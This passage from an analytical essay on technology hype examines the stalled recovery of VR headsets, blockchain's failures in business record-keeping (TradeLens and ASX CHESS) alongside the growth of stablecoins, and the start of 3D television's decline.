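In *Global XR Shipments Rebound Behind Glasses-First Momentum, IDC Reports* (Llamas and Ubrani, 2025), IDC expected shipments of headsets alone to fall by 43% in 2025 and rebound in 2026. This decline is easy to miss because the release also put the whole market at 14.5 million units in 2025, which seems to beat the 2021 peak a year early. That total includes glasses with no display.

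IDC now predicts growth of 79% in 2027, after forecasting a rebound of nearly the same size for 2026. Omdia expects 5% in 2027, with headsets recovering only in 2028. Some manufacturers postponed products, and demand from artificial intelligence pushed up the price of memory chips, which led Meta to charge more for its headsets from April 2026. These problems explain some of the lost sales, but they are no reason to trust the next forecast more than the last.

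### Apple's headset and Meta's losses

Developers at Meta's 2023 conference told CNBC that Apple's entry could push virtual reality into the mainstream. The Vision Pro went on sale in February 2024 for $3,499. Apple publishes no sales figures, but Slashdot's *IDC Estimates Apple Shipped Just 45,000 Vision Pros Last Quarter* reports IDC's estimate that the company shipped 390,000 headsets in 2024. IDC expected shipments of only 45,000 in the last quarter of 2025, although Apple had just released a version with a faster chip. Apple had also cut its online advertising for the headset by more than 95% in America and Britain.

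The Vision Pro's first-year sales were less disappointing than they sound. Before the launch, Fortune (2023) relayed a report that Apple planned to make fewer than 400,000 headsets because the complex design was hard to manufacture. iDrop News' *Is Apple Giving Up on the Vision Pro?* reasons that sales of 390,000 basically met that plan, although some analysts had talked of 800,000. But a shortage can't explain the slow sales since then. Velasco (2026), in *Apple's Next Vision Pro On 'Life Support' As Meta Raises The Stakes*, repeats Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman's claim that many shops don't sell even one a month.

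Omdia's forecast that virtual reality will recover in 2028 relies on a more affordable Vision Pro, and the signs for that are poor. Mendes (2026), in *Component development for cheaper Apple Vision Pro reportedly scrapped*, describes a report that Samsung Display had stopped developing a part for such a model. According to MacRumors' *Apple Reportedly Lays Off 60 Vision Products Group Employees* (2026), Apple dismissed at least 60 people from its Vision Products Group in August. AppleInsider's *Apple Vision Pro's development graveyard exemplifies Apple's '1,000 no's to every yes'* (2026) takes the cancelled models as evidence of restraint. That may be fair, since Apple has always dropped most of what it tries, but it doesn't support Omdia's forecast.

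Meta's Reality Labs division still spends far more than it earns. In the third quarter of 2026, it lost $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). Revenue fell by 6% even though sales of smart glasses grew, so headset revenue must have fallen faster. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) put the division's losses since late 2020 at about $88 billion, and the third-quarter loss brings the total to about $92 billion. Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027.

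Only part of that went on virtual reality. UploadVR reports that in 2022 more than half of the division's spending went on research into augmented reality glasses, which add images to the wearer's view of the real world. A research loss also doesn't mean that Meta loses money on each headset. Meta doesn't publish the figures needed to work out what its headsets alone have cost.

On Meta's October earnings call, Zuckerberg said the company would "only ship new devices when we have major breakthroughs" in virtual reality. GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3* quotes him as still believing that everyday glasses with holographic images "will come through VR first", but he put artificial intelligence ahead of both. His example of a breakthrough was the Meta VR Glasses, which weigh about 100 grams because the computer sits in a separate unit connected by a cable.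 They go on sale in spring 2027 for $1,299.99.

### Whether buyers keep using headsets

Shipment figures don't show how many headsets people still use. The best evidence on use comes from the years just after the peak, and it is discouraging. In October 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that more than half of Quest headsets were no longer in use six months after purchase. A few months later The Verge reported that Meta had sold nearly 20 million Quests and that a Meta executive had told staff that recent buyers were less keen than earlier ones. In 2023 the investment bank Piper Sandler found that 29% of American teenagers owned a headset or had one in the family, but only 4% of owners used it daily and 14% weekly.

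The number of people using headsets roughly equals yearly sales multiplied by the average time a buyer keeps using one. Suppose five million headsets sell each year, half the buyers stop after three months on average, and the rest continue for three years. The overall average is then about 1.6 years, which gives about eight million users. If every buyer continued for three years, the same sales would give 15 million users. More users would also attract more developers, so keeping existing buyers may do more for the market than another price cut.

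People who keep using VR spend money on it. Beat Saber, in which players slice flying blocks in time to music, had earned more than $100 million on Quest headsets alone by October 2021. Gorilla Tag, a game of chase that is popular with children, passed $100 million in 2024. On Steam, the largest shop for PC games, the share of users with a headset connected stayed near 2% for years after 2020 while Steam grew. That looks like a stable audience of enthusiasts, but it also suggests that most PC gamers have had the chance to buy a headset and have chosen not to.

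In workplace training, many people can share one headset. In 2018 Walmart announced that it would use 17,000 headsets to train more than a million American employees, or about one for every 60 people. A technology can therefore become routine in training while selling very few units, and shipment figures will understate how many people use it. Businesses and schools kept buying headsets after the hype. IDC reports that shipments to them grew by 15% in 2024, and Counterpoint found that their demand held up in 2026 while consumers bought less. Companies in China also use headsets to control robots remotely and to record the movements from which robots learn, which hardly anyone was promising in 2021.

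However, good results in training don't always require a headset. In a well-known 2002 trial, surgeons who had practised on a virtual reality simulator removed a gallbladder 29% faster than colleagues who had not, and made about a sixth as many errors. The simulator used an ordinary monitor, so the benefit came from rehearsing the movements safely rather than from immersion.

### Two readings of the slump

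Optimists can argue that weight is the main obstacle and that the slump will end when lighter devices arrive. Removing one obstacle revived virtual reality in 2012, and the Meta VR Glasses weigh a fifth as much as a Quest 3. Sellers quotes Omdia's Qiran Ju as saying that consumers are increasingly willing to "trade some immersion for less friction", and the rising sales of display glasses support this. The timing of the slump is also partly bad luck, since Meta had no new Quest to sell and had to raise the price of the old ones.

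This is plausible, but Ju's remark also counts against it. People who give up immersion for comfort lose what makes virtual reality different from a screen. The new glasses will also cost more than twice the Quest 3's launch price of $499, and a lighter headset doesn't help players who feel ill when they move with a thumbstick. Reducing the weight should solve the problem of unused headsets if weight is the only cause, but not if owners ran out of reasons to put them on.

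Pessimists see a stable niche that depends on one company's losses. Meta made 90% of the mixed reality headsets shipped in the second quarter of 2026, and IDC says that its advertising business pays for "aggressive hardware subsidies". Meta's *Save the Date* calls the company the biggest investor in virtual reality. Few consumers have had to pay the full cost of their headsets and the research behind them, so unsubsidised use is hard to measure.

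But the niche would probably survive without Meta, though it would be smaller. Simulators and design studios kept buying after VPL and Virtuality collapsed, when the equipment was far worse. Sony still sells a headset for its games console. *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) notes that Valve, which owns Steam, launched its own headset the day before Meta showed its glasses. Valve also earns a commission on the games that owners buy. The planned cut in Reality Labs' losses will be a partial test. If headset use holds steady while Meta spends less, the subsidy mattered less than pessimists think.

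For now, virtual reality is better described as surviving in a niche. Zuckerberg's target is a billion people in the metaverse. IDC expects shipments of mixed reality headsets to reach 10.4 million a year by 2030, which may be optimistic given its forecasting record. Steady growth to that level would mean about 31 million headsets from 2026 through 2030, or roughly 3% of a billion. Zuckerberg could still reach his target if most of those people visited the metaverse on phones, but Meta has put Horizon Worlds, its main virtual world, into maintenance mode.

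### Would smart glasses count as a recovery?

Meta has had more success with its Ray-Ban smart glasses than with its headsets. Most have a camera, speakers and an artificial intelligence assistant, but no display. UploadVR reports that over 7 million were sold in 2025 and that daily use tripled in a year. IDC expects the industry to ship 13.6 million glasses without displays in 2026, more than four times its figure for mixed reality headsets.

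Growth may already be uneven. *AI glasses shipments surged 263% in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) cites Counterpoint's count. *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (TechNode, 2026) uses IDC's figure, which covers a wider category, and mentions a first decline in China. *CINNO·XResearch：三季度国内消费级AI/AR设备销量24.0万台 同比增长10%* (观点网, 2026) reports that Chinese consumer sales of smart glasses and similar devices grew 10% in the third quarter, compared with 108% in the first. It attributes the slowdown to a pullback in glasses without screens, while sales of self-contained glasses with a display more than doubled.

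Success for Meta's Ray-Ban glasses wouldn't improve virtual reality's record, because people buy them to take photographs and ask questions, which makes them a different product from a headset. "Software as a service", by contrast, was an old product under a new name. Meta makes both the glasses and the headsets, with some of the same engineers, so its shareholders might recover their money even if headsets never earn back their investment.

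Display glasses are more closely related to virtual reality headsets, and both descend from Sutherland's see-through headset. Still, Omdia describes the most common type of display glasses as mainly a personal screen for watching films and playing games. These glasses compete with televisions and laptops, and most owners never use them to enter a virtual environment.

The Meta VR Glasses could test whether weight was the bottleneck, because they are light enough and Meta sells them as virtual reality. Sales alone won't settle the question, since Meta also advertises them as a private cinema. Someone would have to find out how many of the first buyers still wear the glasses after six months, and whether they use them for anything a flat screen can't do.

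## Blockchain

Blockchain did what its designers intended from the start, but most of the companies that tried it could have used an ordinary database. Its problem was therefore different from that of speech recognition and virtual reality, which both revived when engineers replaced a weak component. People also use the word "blockchain" for cryptocurrencies and digital dollars, which have done much better with investors, so promoters of a struggling business project can point to those instead.

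### How a blockchain works

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and extend by agreement, with no single operator in charge. The first was built for Bitcoin, a digital currency that someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto proposed in 2008 and launched in 2009. Digital money is easy to copy, so someone has to prevent people from spending the same coin twice. Banks do this by keeping the accounts, and Nakamoto wanted to do it without a bank.

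Suppose Alice pays Bob in bitcoin. She signs a message with a secret key and sends it to the network, where other computers check the signature and confirm that she still has the coins. Some of these computers, called miners, gather recent payments into a block and compete to add it to the record. To win, a miner has to find a number that solves a mathematical puzzle, which takes an enormous amount of trial and error. The software adjusts the difficulty so that a miner succeeds about every ten minutes. The winner earns new bitcoins and fees, the other computers check the block and add it to their copies of the record, and the miners start on the next block.

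Each block contains a hash of the block before it. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing a single character of the data gives a completely different code. If Alice tried to erase her payment to Bob, the hash of the block that recorded it would no longer match the one stored in the next block. To hide the change, she would have to solve the puzzle again for that block and every later one, and overtake the miners still extending the original chain. She would have practically no chance unless she controlled about half of the network's computing power.

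This security makes Bitcoin slow. A block originally held up to a million bytes and a typical payment takes about 250, so each block had room for 4,000 payments, or about seven a second. Wüst and Gervais, in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, give the same figure and compare it with Visa's central system, which can handle peaks of more than 50,000. The two computer scientists, from ETH Zurich, thought that Bitcoin could reach about 66 a second without becoming less secure. Adding more computers doesn't help, because each one repeats the same checks. Mining also uses about as much electricity as a medium-sized country. (Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain by value, replaced mining in 2022 with a system of deposits that participants lose if they cheat, and cut its electricity use by more than 99%.)

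Companies mostly chose "permissioned" blockchains, which only approved members can extend. Members know each other's identities, so they can vote on each block instead of racing to solve a puzzle. Voting is much faster, but it takes many more messages as the group grows. If every member sends its vote to every other, 10 members exchange 90 messages in a round and 100 members exchange 9,900. The resulting system is slower than a single database and harder to repair. Somebody also has to decide who may join, and Wüst and Gervais point out that a permissioned blockchain therefore resembles a centrally run database.

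### When an ordinary database would do

Wüst and Gervais turned the choice into a series of questions. A "writer" is anyone who can add to the record.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is there data to store? | Next question | No blockchain |
| Is there more than one writer? | Next question | No blockchain |
| Can the writers use a trusted operator that is always online? | No blockchain | Next question |
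| Do the writers all know who the others are? | Next question | Open blockchain, like Bitcoin |
| Do they all trust one another? | No blockchain | Next question |
| Does the public need to check the record? | Permissioned blockchain, open to readers | Permissioned blockchain, private |

The third question decides most business cases. A project that involves several companies nearly always has data to store and more than one writer, so it passes the first two. The last three matter only if the companies cannot agree on a trusted operator. The level of trust required is fairly low, since the companies don't have to like the operator as long as contracts, auditors and courts give it good reasons to keep accurate records. Stock exchanges and card networks already work this way.

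Bitcoin passes the test, because its users are strangers who want to do without an operator. Payments between banks are a less clear case. The central bank is a trusted party, but Wüst and Gervais suggest that it might prefer to license the banks and let them record payments among themselves. A permissioned blockchain would then make sense.

Supply chains were one of the most popular proposed uses, and they fare worse. A blockchain can stop people from changing a record, but a warehouse worker still has to enter it truthfully. Wüst and Gervais argue that if companies can't trust these entries, the blockchain will hold false data, and if they can, a shared database is enough. Skuchain, which sold a blockchain system for supply chains, acknowledged to them that a single source of truth would be enough for most supply chain features.

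That argument doesn't cover a supplier who records a late delivery honestly and then wants to change the date once a dispute begins. A blockchain would prevent the change, but so would a signed and dated receipt, which costs much less.

*Do you need a Blockchain? Probably less than Wüst and Gervais think you do* (Gerard, 2018) calls Wüst and Gervais's paper worthwhile but still too optimistic about the need for blockchain. Gerard argues that a company's real problem is usually untidy data in incompatible formats. A company that only wants a record nobody can quietly rewrite may just need Git, the free tool programmers use to track changes to their code. If Gerard is right, a blockchain project can save money for reasons unrelated to blockchain, because the companies have to agree on common formats before they start. *A Decision Framework for Blockchain Adoption* (Capocasale and Perboli, 2022)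 likewise observes that decision-makers adopt blockchain for the wrong reasons or choose it over more suitable tools.

### Gartner's forecasts

By the autumn of 2019, companies were losing interest in blockchain. Gartner (2019) correctly reported in October that the technology was sliding into the Trough of Disillusionment and that most business projects were "stuck in experimentation mode". It also predicted that the market would begin to climb out of the trough by 2021, as practical uses that only blockchain could support continued to appear.

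Investors did return in 2021, when cryptocurrency prices and venture investment both reached records, but business use didn't follow. We.trade, a trade-finance platform owned by European banks, closed in 2022, and two of the best-known company projects ended later that year, in November. Gartner's forecast was about business projects, so it was wrong.

Gartner also expected blockchain platforms to be scalable and to work together by 2023. They still connect awkwardly, partly through "bridges" that lock up coins on one blockchain so that equivalent ones can circulate on another. *Mapping Stablecoin Supply* (Ahmed and Bhattacharya, 2026) found $17 billion of digital dollars in these bridges. A third prediction, that blockchain would become fully scalable by 2028, isn't due yet.

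The most quoted forecast came from Gartner, which predicted in June 2019 that the business value added by blockchain would grow to slightly more than $176 billion by 2025 and exceed $3.1 trillion by 2030. On 23 October, Gartner repeated the $3.1 trillion figure but said half of it, or $1.55 trillion, would come "by 2025", nearly nine times its June figure for that year.

The figures don't fit together even if the June forecast gave the value for a single year and the October one a running total. Adding $176 billion in every year from 2019 to 2025 would bring the total to only about $1.2 trillion. The forecasts also imply very different growth rates. Reaching $3.1 trillion in five years takes growth of 78% a year from $176 billion, but 15% from $1.55 trillion.

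Neither release defines "business value". It could mean the sales of blockchain companies, the costs their customers save, or the worth of deals that would not have happened without blockchain. Measuring savings would require knowing what each customer would have spent with an ordinary database. And if a company saves money by cleaning up its data for a blockchain project, an analyst could credit all of the savings to blockchain or none. The forecast has a number and a deadline, but without a definition, nobody can show in 2030 that it was wrong unless every plausible measure falls far short.

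### TradeLens

Sending a container abroad can involve dozens of companies and public authorities, many of which still exchange paper documents. In 2018 the Danish shipping company Maersk and IBM announced TradeLens, a blockchain platform meant to limit the industry's "costly paper trail" (Reuters, *Maersk, IBM discontinue shipping blockchain platform*, 2022).

To work well, TradeLens needed Maersk's rivals to put their data on a platform that Maersk had helped to build. IBM's *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers* (2020) announced that two of the largest rivals, CMA CGM and MSC, which had 560 ships, had connected their systems. Together with Maersk, they carried nearly half of the world's containers. But DiCaprio's *Five Lesson from 2022’s Blockchain Failures* recounts that other operators liked the idea but didn't want to join TradeLens, so they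 formed their own network, GSBN.

Maersk and IBM announced the end of TradeLens on 29 November 2022. Maersk said the companies had developed "a viable platform" but had not achieved the "full global industry collaboration" TradeLens needed, so the business could not meet its financial targets.

The rivals who stayed away had reason to worry about strengthening a competitor, revealing who their customers were, and having too little say over fees and rules. Blockchain reduces the risk that Maersk could secretly alter a shipping record, but that probably wasn't their concern, and blockchain doesn't change who owns a platform. GSBN also used blockchain, which suggests that its members objected to the owners of TradeLens rather than to the software.

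Joint ownership would have dealt with this more directly. In 1973, banks created SWIFT, a cooperative that carries payment messages between them. Shipping companies could have set up a similar cooperative with an ordinary database.

In *Blockchain's weakest links*, a master's thesis based partly on interviews, Wafula (2023) names three obstacles to the adoption of TradeLens: the expense of implementing blockchain, disputes over how to govern the platform, and a lack of international cooperation.

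### The Australian settlement system

ASX, the company that runs Australia's main stock exchange, also runs CHESS, the system that records who owns shares and exchanges them for money after a trade. CHESS is more than 25 years old. ASX began looking for a replacement in 2015 and in 2017 hired Digital Asset, a start-up, to build one on a distributed ledger, a category that includes blockchains. Euromoney's *What went wrong with the ASX blockchain landmark?* calls the choice a leap of faith. After several delays, ASX asked the consultancy Accenture to review the work. In November 2022, ASX published the review, halted the project and said it would write off up to A$255 million (US$173 million).

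Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) found that ASX was "the central source of truth and final arbiter of outcomes", which removed many of the benefits of a distributed ledger. Because ASX was a trusted operator that was always online, Wüst and Gervais's third question would have ruled out a blockchain before development began. Brokers would have received only snapshots of the data from ASX and gained little from having the ledger process the business rules.

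The drawbacks were much easier to find. Each transaction had to go from the main application to the ledger, wait for the ledger's computers to agree, and come back. If a second transaction tried to change the same shareholding in the meantime, it failed and had to start again. Changes to different holdings could run at the same time, but changes to the same one had to queue. If each round trip took a tenth of a second, 100,000 changes to one holding would take almost three hours. Engineers tried to save time by grouping transactions into batches, but the software limited batch size, and a batch that failed halfway could require repair by hand. According to Accenture, settlement runs with more than 100,000 transactions failed because of data problems or because they ran out of time.

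Digital Asset had delivered 63% of the planned work for testing, most of it features that users would see. It still had to deliver 77% of the work on non-functional requirements such as speed and reliability. Fixing the known problems would also mean changing about 45% of the features already in testing.

Accenture also found many problems with the management. ASX and Digital Asset kept separate lists of risks, rated them on different scales, and had yet to agree on 60% of the risks in the delivery plan. Digital Asset tested its software without the ledger, so speed problems emerged late. The code itself was good and did the same work as the old system's in half as many lines.

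ARN's *Misaligned views led towards $250m ASX CHESS project failure* reports that ASX dropped its plan to put a distributed ledger at the core of its CHESS replacement. Joe Longo, the head of Australia's market regulator, called it "altogether unsatisfactory" that such findings had emerged so late (Bragg, 2022, *ASIC and RBA urge ASX to address 'serious deficiencies' in CHESS replacement*). ASX had said in 2022 that the project was "progressing well", according to iTnews' *ASX faces $20.5m penalty for failed blockchain-based system replacement*. In June 2026 it admitted misleading conduct over its 2022 statements and agreed to pay the $20.5m penalty.

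### Whether bad management was to blame

DiCaprio, the chief economist of R3, a company that sells distributed ledgers, looked at five blockchain failures from 2022, including TradeLens and ASX, and writes that "the technology is not the culprit." The projects used different software, some public and some private, and much of it worked well elsewhere. She puts more weight on cost, regulation and the difficulty of persuading others to join. Digital Asset's chief executive, Yuval Rooz, told Euromoney that his technology could run the world's three largest stock markets, and pointed to working systems at Deutsche Börse, Goldman Sachs and Broadridge. *The closure of TradeLens*, from the Port of Barcelona's PierNext, also says that TradeLens had shown the technology could work.

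Later events at ASX support this defence. The Straits Times' *Australia’s ASX says ‘turning point’ reached after trading outages* (2026) reports three years of outages and settlement delays, after which the regulator ordered ASX to hold an extra A$150 million in capital. The Business Times' *RBA says ASX clearing facilities still fall short in key areas* (2026) reports that Australia's central bank still found fault with ASX's governance and risk management in September 2026. A company with these problems might well have failed to deliver an ordinary database too.

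But the variety of software is weaker evidence than DiCaprio thinks. TradeLens and ASX used different products, but both chose to have several computers agree on a record that one operator could have kept. Another of her five cases, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed because its managers misused customers' money, so its failure is little evidence for or against blockchain.

With good management, ASX might have finished its system, but the system would still have been slower and more complicated than it needed to be. Bad management explains why ASX spent so much before it stopped, but it had so little to gain by continuing because of the technology it chose.

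Promoters' main argument for blockchain was that it would let rivals work together without having to trust any one of them. If TradeLens failed because the rivals wouldn't work together, as its defenders say, then blockchain didn't do what it was meant to do.

Some companies' blockchain projects have lasted. DiCaprio mentions Spunta, which Italian banks use to reconcile their records of payments to each other. It fits Wüst and Gervais's test quite well, because each bank keeps its own books and has no particular reason to accept another bank's records.

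### Bitcoin and the hype cycle

Nakamoto described Bitcoin as electronic cash. At seven payments a second, the network could process about 600,000 a day, enough for each person on Earth to make one payment every 36 years. Bitcoin's unstable price has been harder to fix than this limit, which engineers have since worked around with systems such as the Lightning Network. The Lightning Network handles most payments separately and records only the net result on the blockchain.

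| Peak price of one bitcoin | Price in the slump that followed | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| About $1,150, late 2013 | About $200, early 2015 | 83% |
| About $19,700, December 2017 | About $3,200, December 2018 | 84% |
| About $69,000, November 2021 | About $15,500, November 2022 | 78% |
| About $126,000, October 2025 | About $60,000, late 2026 | 52% |

The last price comes from CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026). Someone who put $1,000 of rent money into bitcoin at the 2025 peak would have had less than $480 a year later. El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender in 2021, but few residents used it much, and in 2025 the government stopped requiring shops to accept it.

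Gerard complains that promoters use the hype cycle to excuse each slump. They often add that people once doubted the internet too. He thinks this comparison is only ever an excuse for Bitcoin's failure in the wider market.

Bitcoin's promoters have been right three times that its price would recover. Anyone who bought near the peak in 2017 and waited four years made money. But the price can recover because investors return, even if nobody uses bitcoin to buy groceries. To support the comparison with the internet, promoters would have to show that payments in bitcoin kept growing through its slumps, as internet use did through the dot-com crash.

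Promoters can also carry the excuse from one use of blockchain to another. When cryptocurrency prices soared in 2021, someone selling blockchain software to companies could present the boom as the start of the climb that Gartner had predicted, although TradeLens and the ASX system had less than two years left. Time limits are also a problem for promoters, because Gartner's slowest category, "long-fuse" technologies, can take up to two decades to mature, and Bitcoin will be 20 in January 2029.

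### Digital dollars

Stablecoins are digital tokens that their issuers try to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Liang and Neiman (2026) explain in *Stablecoins After GENIUS* that companies developed them because volatility limited the use of currencies like Bitcoin in ordinary payments. A customer gives the issuer a dollar and receives a token, which can then pass from person to person on a blockchain. The issuer invests the dollar in safe assets, such as short-term American government debt, and pays it back when somebody returns the token.

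Stablecoin issuers keep the interest on their reserves. At 4%, reserves of $270 billion would earn almost $11 billion a year, so stablecoins don't depend on a rich parent company the way Meta's headsets do. Tether and Circle account for 95% of the stablecoins backed by reserves.

But the issuer is a central party that everyone has to trust. Wüst and Gervais noticed this in Ripple, an earlier system where dollars on the ledger were promises by whichever company had issued them. They concluded that Ripple moved the need for trust from one set of institutions to another. In March 2023 Circle's coin, USDC, briefly fell below one dollar because part of its reserves was in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed.

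A stablecoin issuer could simply run a database, but a blockchain lets people hold and send dollars at any hour, across borders, without opening an account with the issuer or a bank. Programs can also move the money automatically when some condition is met. Liang and Neiman see advantages in cost and speed, but add that some of the inefficiency in ordinary payments is deliberate, because it makes illegal transfers harder. Part of the stablecoin's advantage may therefore come from avoiding checks that banks have to make, and could shrink as regulators apply similar checks to stablecoins.

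The United States gave stablecoins a legal framework in July 2025 with the GENIUS Act. Issuers may count government debt as reserves only if it matures within 93 days, and they can't pay interest to holders. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) describes the main banking regulator's final rule, which covers reserves, redemption, audits and supervision, and takes effect on 18 January 2027. The regulator left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule.

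The law did not set off a boom. McKinsey's *Stablecoins in payments* puts the supply of stablecoins at less than $30 billion in 2020 and more than $300 billion by early 2026. But Ahmed and Bhattacharya found that supply had been flat since October 2025 and was about $300 billion in August 2026. It then fell to $283.62 billion by 27 November, 5.55% lower than a month earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion* (2026). CoinLab calls the monthly drop the sharpest since May 2022, when TerraUSD, a stablecoin with no dollar reserves, collapsed.

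### Payments or trading?

McKinsey and the data firm Artemis Analytics found that about $390 billion of stablecoin transactions in 2025 were ordinary payments, such as wages, remittances and suppliers' bills. That is about 1% of the $35 trillion annual total that promoters like to cite, and 0.02% of all payments in the world. Most of the rest was trading, exchanges moving money between their own wallets, and programs sending the same funds back and forth.

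Stablecoin transaction volume overstates real payments even with the obvious noise removed. Rolfe reports in *The Stablecoin Volume Illusion* that Visa's tracker recorded $4.6 trillion in 30 days, and $1.1 trillion after filtering out bots and transfers within exchanges. Even the filtered figure is equivalent to more than $13 trillion a year, over 30 times McKinsey's estimate of real payments.

Still, those payments more than doubled in a year. Payments between businesses reached $226 billion, more than eight times as much as in 2024. Payroll and remittances came to $90 billion. McKinsey compares that $90 billion with more than $100 trillion of such payments worldwide, most of which never cross a border and already cost little. Only about $1.2 trillion crosses a border, where stablecoins could help most. The $90 billion would be 7.5% of that market if all of it were cross-border, which is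 no longer trivial, but the true share must be lower because some of it was domestic.

Of the $269 billion of reserve-backed stablecoins in July 2026, Ahmed and Bhattacharya traced $76 billion to cryptocurrency exchanges and $53 billion to bridges, lending programs and similar services. They could not identify who held the remaining 52%. If each coin changes hands once a month, $390 billion of payments a year requires only about $33 billion of coins, so much of the unidentified 52% is probably savings or idle balances.

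The same coin can serve different purposes on different blockchains. About 70% of the Tether coins on Ethereum are on exchanges, compared with under 5% of those on Tron, a cheaper network. Whale Alert's *Kaiko data shows $12B in stablecoin redemptions over 30 days* (2026) reports that most of the autumn fall in supply came from Ethereum, while Tron was comparatively stable. Trading balances seem to have shrunk with the cryptocurrency market, while people who held stablecoins for other reasons seem to have mostly kept them.

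Stablecoin payments also allow a rough check on Gartner's forecast for 2025. Even on the generous assumption that every one of those payments saved somebody 5% of its value, the savings would come to about $20 billion. That is only a ninth of the lower of Gartner's two figures, so other uses would have to supply the rest.

Tokenised assets are unlikely to fill the gap soon. These are shares, bonds or fund units that a company issues or records on a blockchain. Some fund managers already use stablecoins to pay dividends on them automatically, and settling trades in minutes instead of a day would reduce the risk that one side fails to pay. But McKinsey found that stablecoin payments settle only about $8 billion a year of trades in tokenised and similar assets, compared with $200 trillion of settlement worldwide. The $8 billion excludes trades settled by other means, but it suggests the market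 is still at the trial stage. Tokenised assets also still need a trusted party, because holders rely on the law to make the issuer honour the token.

### How each claim turned out

**Blockchain for company record-keeping** failed to change how whole industries keep their records, which was the promise that attracted the money. Gartner's forecast of $3.1 trillion by 2030 still has four years to run, but a market on course for that figure would have produced some large and obvious successes by now. Spunta and the securities platforms at a few exchanges and banks have survived only as niche uses.

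Cryptocurrency has also failed as everyday **money**. Nakamoto set no deadline, but after almost 18 years most holders still buy bitcoin hoping to sell it for more dollars. The growth of stablecoins is evidence against the original idea, since people who wanted to pay through a blockchain mostly chose to do it in dollars.

**Speculation** has succeeded as a business. CoinLab values the cryptocurrency market at $2.08 trillion, and traders pay their own fees, so nobody has to subsidise it. Speculators themselves don't necessarily do well. Bitcoin earns no profits and pays no interest, so each buyer's gain has to come from a later buyer. The market's survival also doesn't show that the technology is useful for anything else.

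**Dollar transfers** are the only claim still unresolved. They have paying users and are growing fast, but from a tiny base, and the supply of stablecoins is falling. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has said the supply could reach $3 trillion by 2030, which would now require growth of nearly 80% a year. Banks are introducing instant payments and digital tokens of their own. Liang and Neiman think stablecoins could grow substantially alongside these, or languish if the alternatives improve faster. McKinsey's estimate of real payments is the figure to follow, because it can rise even when traders are leaving.

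## 3D television

3D television failed more clearly than virtual reality or blockchain. Manufacturers shipped about 113 million 3D sets from 2010 to 2013, but few owners used the feature much, and by 2017 every major manufacturer had dropped it. The sets worked as advertised, so 3D television was what Linden and Fenn call a "ghost", a technology that works but lacks enough interested users. For several years, rising shipments made the lack of interest easy to miss.

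### How the glasses worked

Each eye sees the world from a slightly different position, and the brain uses the difference between the two views to judge depth. A 3D television shows a separate picture for each eye, and the viewer's glasses let each eye see only its own.

With active-shutter glasses, the set alternates between left-eye and right-eye pictures, showing 60 of each per second, and the lenses darken in turn so that each eye sees only its own picture. Each eye gets a full-resolution picture, but the glasses dim it and need a battery. Digital TV News' *3D TV Forecast to Reach 3.2 Million Global Shipments in 2010* (2011) also lists other drawbacks: the glasses' cost, their weight and the chance that a pair might not work with another set.

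On televisions that use polarised glasses, a film on the screen polarises the light from odd and even rows of pixels differently, and each lens lets through light from only the odd or only the even rows. The glasses are light and cheap and need no power, but each eye gets only half the rows, or 540 of the 1,080 on a high-definition set.

The picture was good enough to please people. Jenny Read, a vision scientist at Newcastle University, gave new televisions to households that subscribed to the satellite broadcaster BSkyB and asked them to report on their viewing every day for eight weeks. According to Display Daily's *Recent Report Studies User Experience with Home Use of 3D TV*, participants enjoyed television and films more in 3D than in 2D, and many chose to watch something in 3D at least once a week. They hadn't paid for their sets, so they may have been easier to please than ordinary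 buyers.

### Rising shipments and closing channels

James Cameron's 3D film Avatar opened in December 2009 and earned $2.8 billion. Television executives expected it to sell 3D sets and hoped people would pay for 3D channels (Nakashima, 2012, *Who's watching?*). Manufacturers also needed a new reason for people to buy televisions. Total shipments grew by 18% in 2010, but TV Technology's *Sales of 3DTV Sets Expected to Reach 100M Worldwide by 2014* reported a forecast of under 4% growth for 2011, as fewer households had an old tube set to replace.

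Panasonic and Samsung launched 3D sets in America in the first half of 2010. The sports broadcaster ESPN started a 3D channel in June, in time for the football World Cup. By July every leading manufacturer had a 3D model, according to Digital TV News' *3D TV Shipments Expected to Reach 3.4M in 2010* (2010).

The research firm DisplaySearch kept raising its forecasts. Digital TV News' *DisplaySearch Upgrades 3D-Capable TV Shipment Forecast* (2010) gives the firm's April figures, and HDTV Magazine's *3DTV Shipment Forecasts Increase* (2010) compares its July forecast with one from its competitor iSuppli. The figures for actual shipments are DisplaySearch's own later counts, from Advanced Television's *Global 3D TV sales up 72%* (2013) and Sports Video Group's *3D TV Sales Up 8.3% in 2013* (2014).

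| Millions of 3D sets | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisplaySearch forecast, April 2010 | 2.5 | | | 27 | |
| DisplaySearch forecast, July 2010 | 3.4 | | | | 42.9 |
| iSuppli forecast, July 2010 | 4.2 | | | | 60.5 |
| DisplaySearch forecast, January 2011 | 3.2 | 18 | | | 91 |
| Actual shipments | 2.3 | 24.1 | 41.5 | 45.0 | |
| Share of all flat-panel sets | | 11% | 19% | 20.6% | |

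DisplaySearch more than doubled its 3D TV forecast for 2014 within six months, although its analysts found 2010 "slightly disappointing". They thought competition was forcing manufacturers to include 3D whether or not buyers asked for it. One of them, Paul Gray, complained in the same release that manufacturers had forgotten that "a TV is a tool to watch content".

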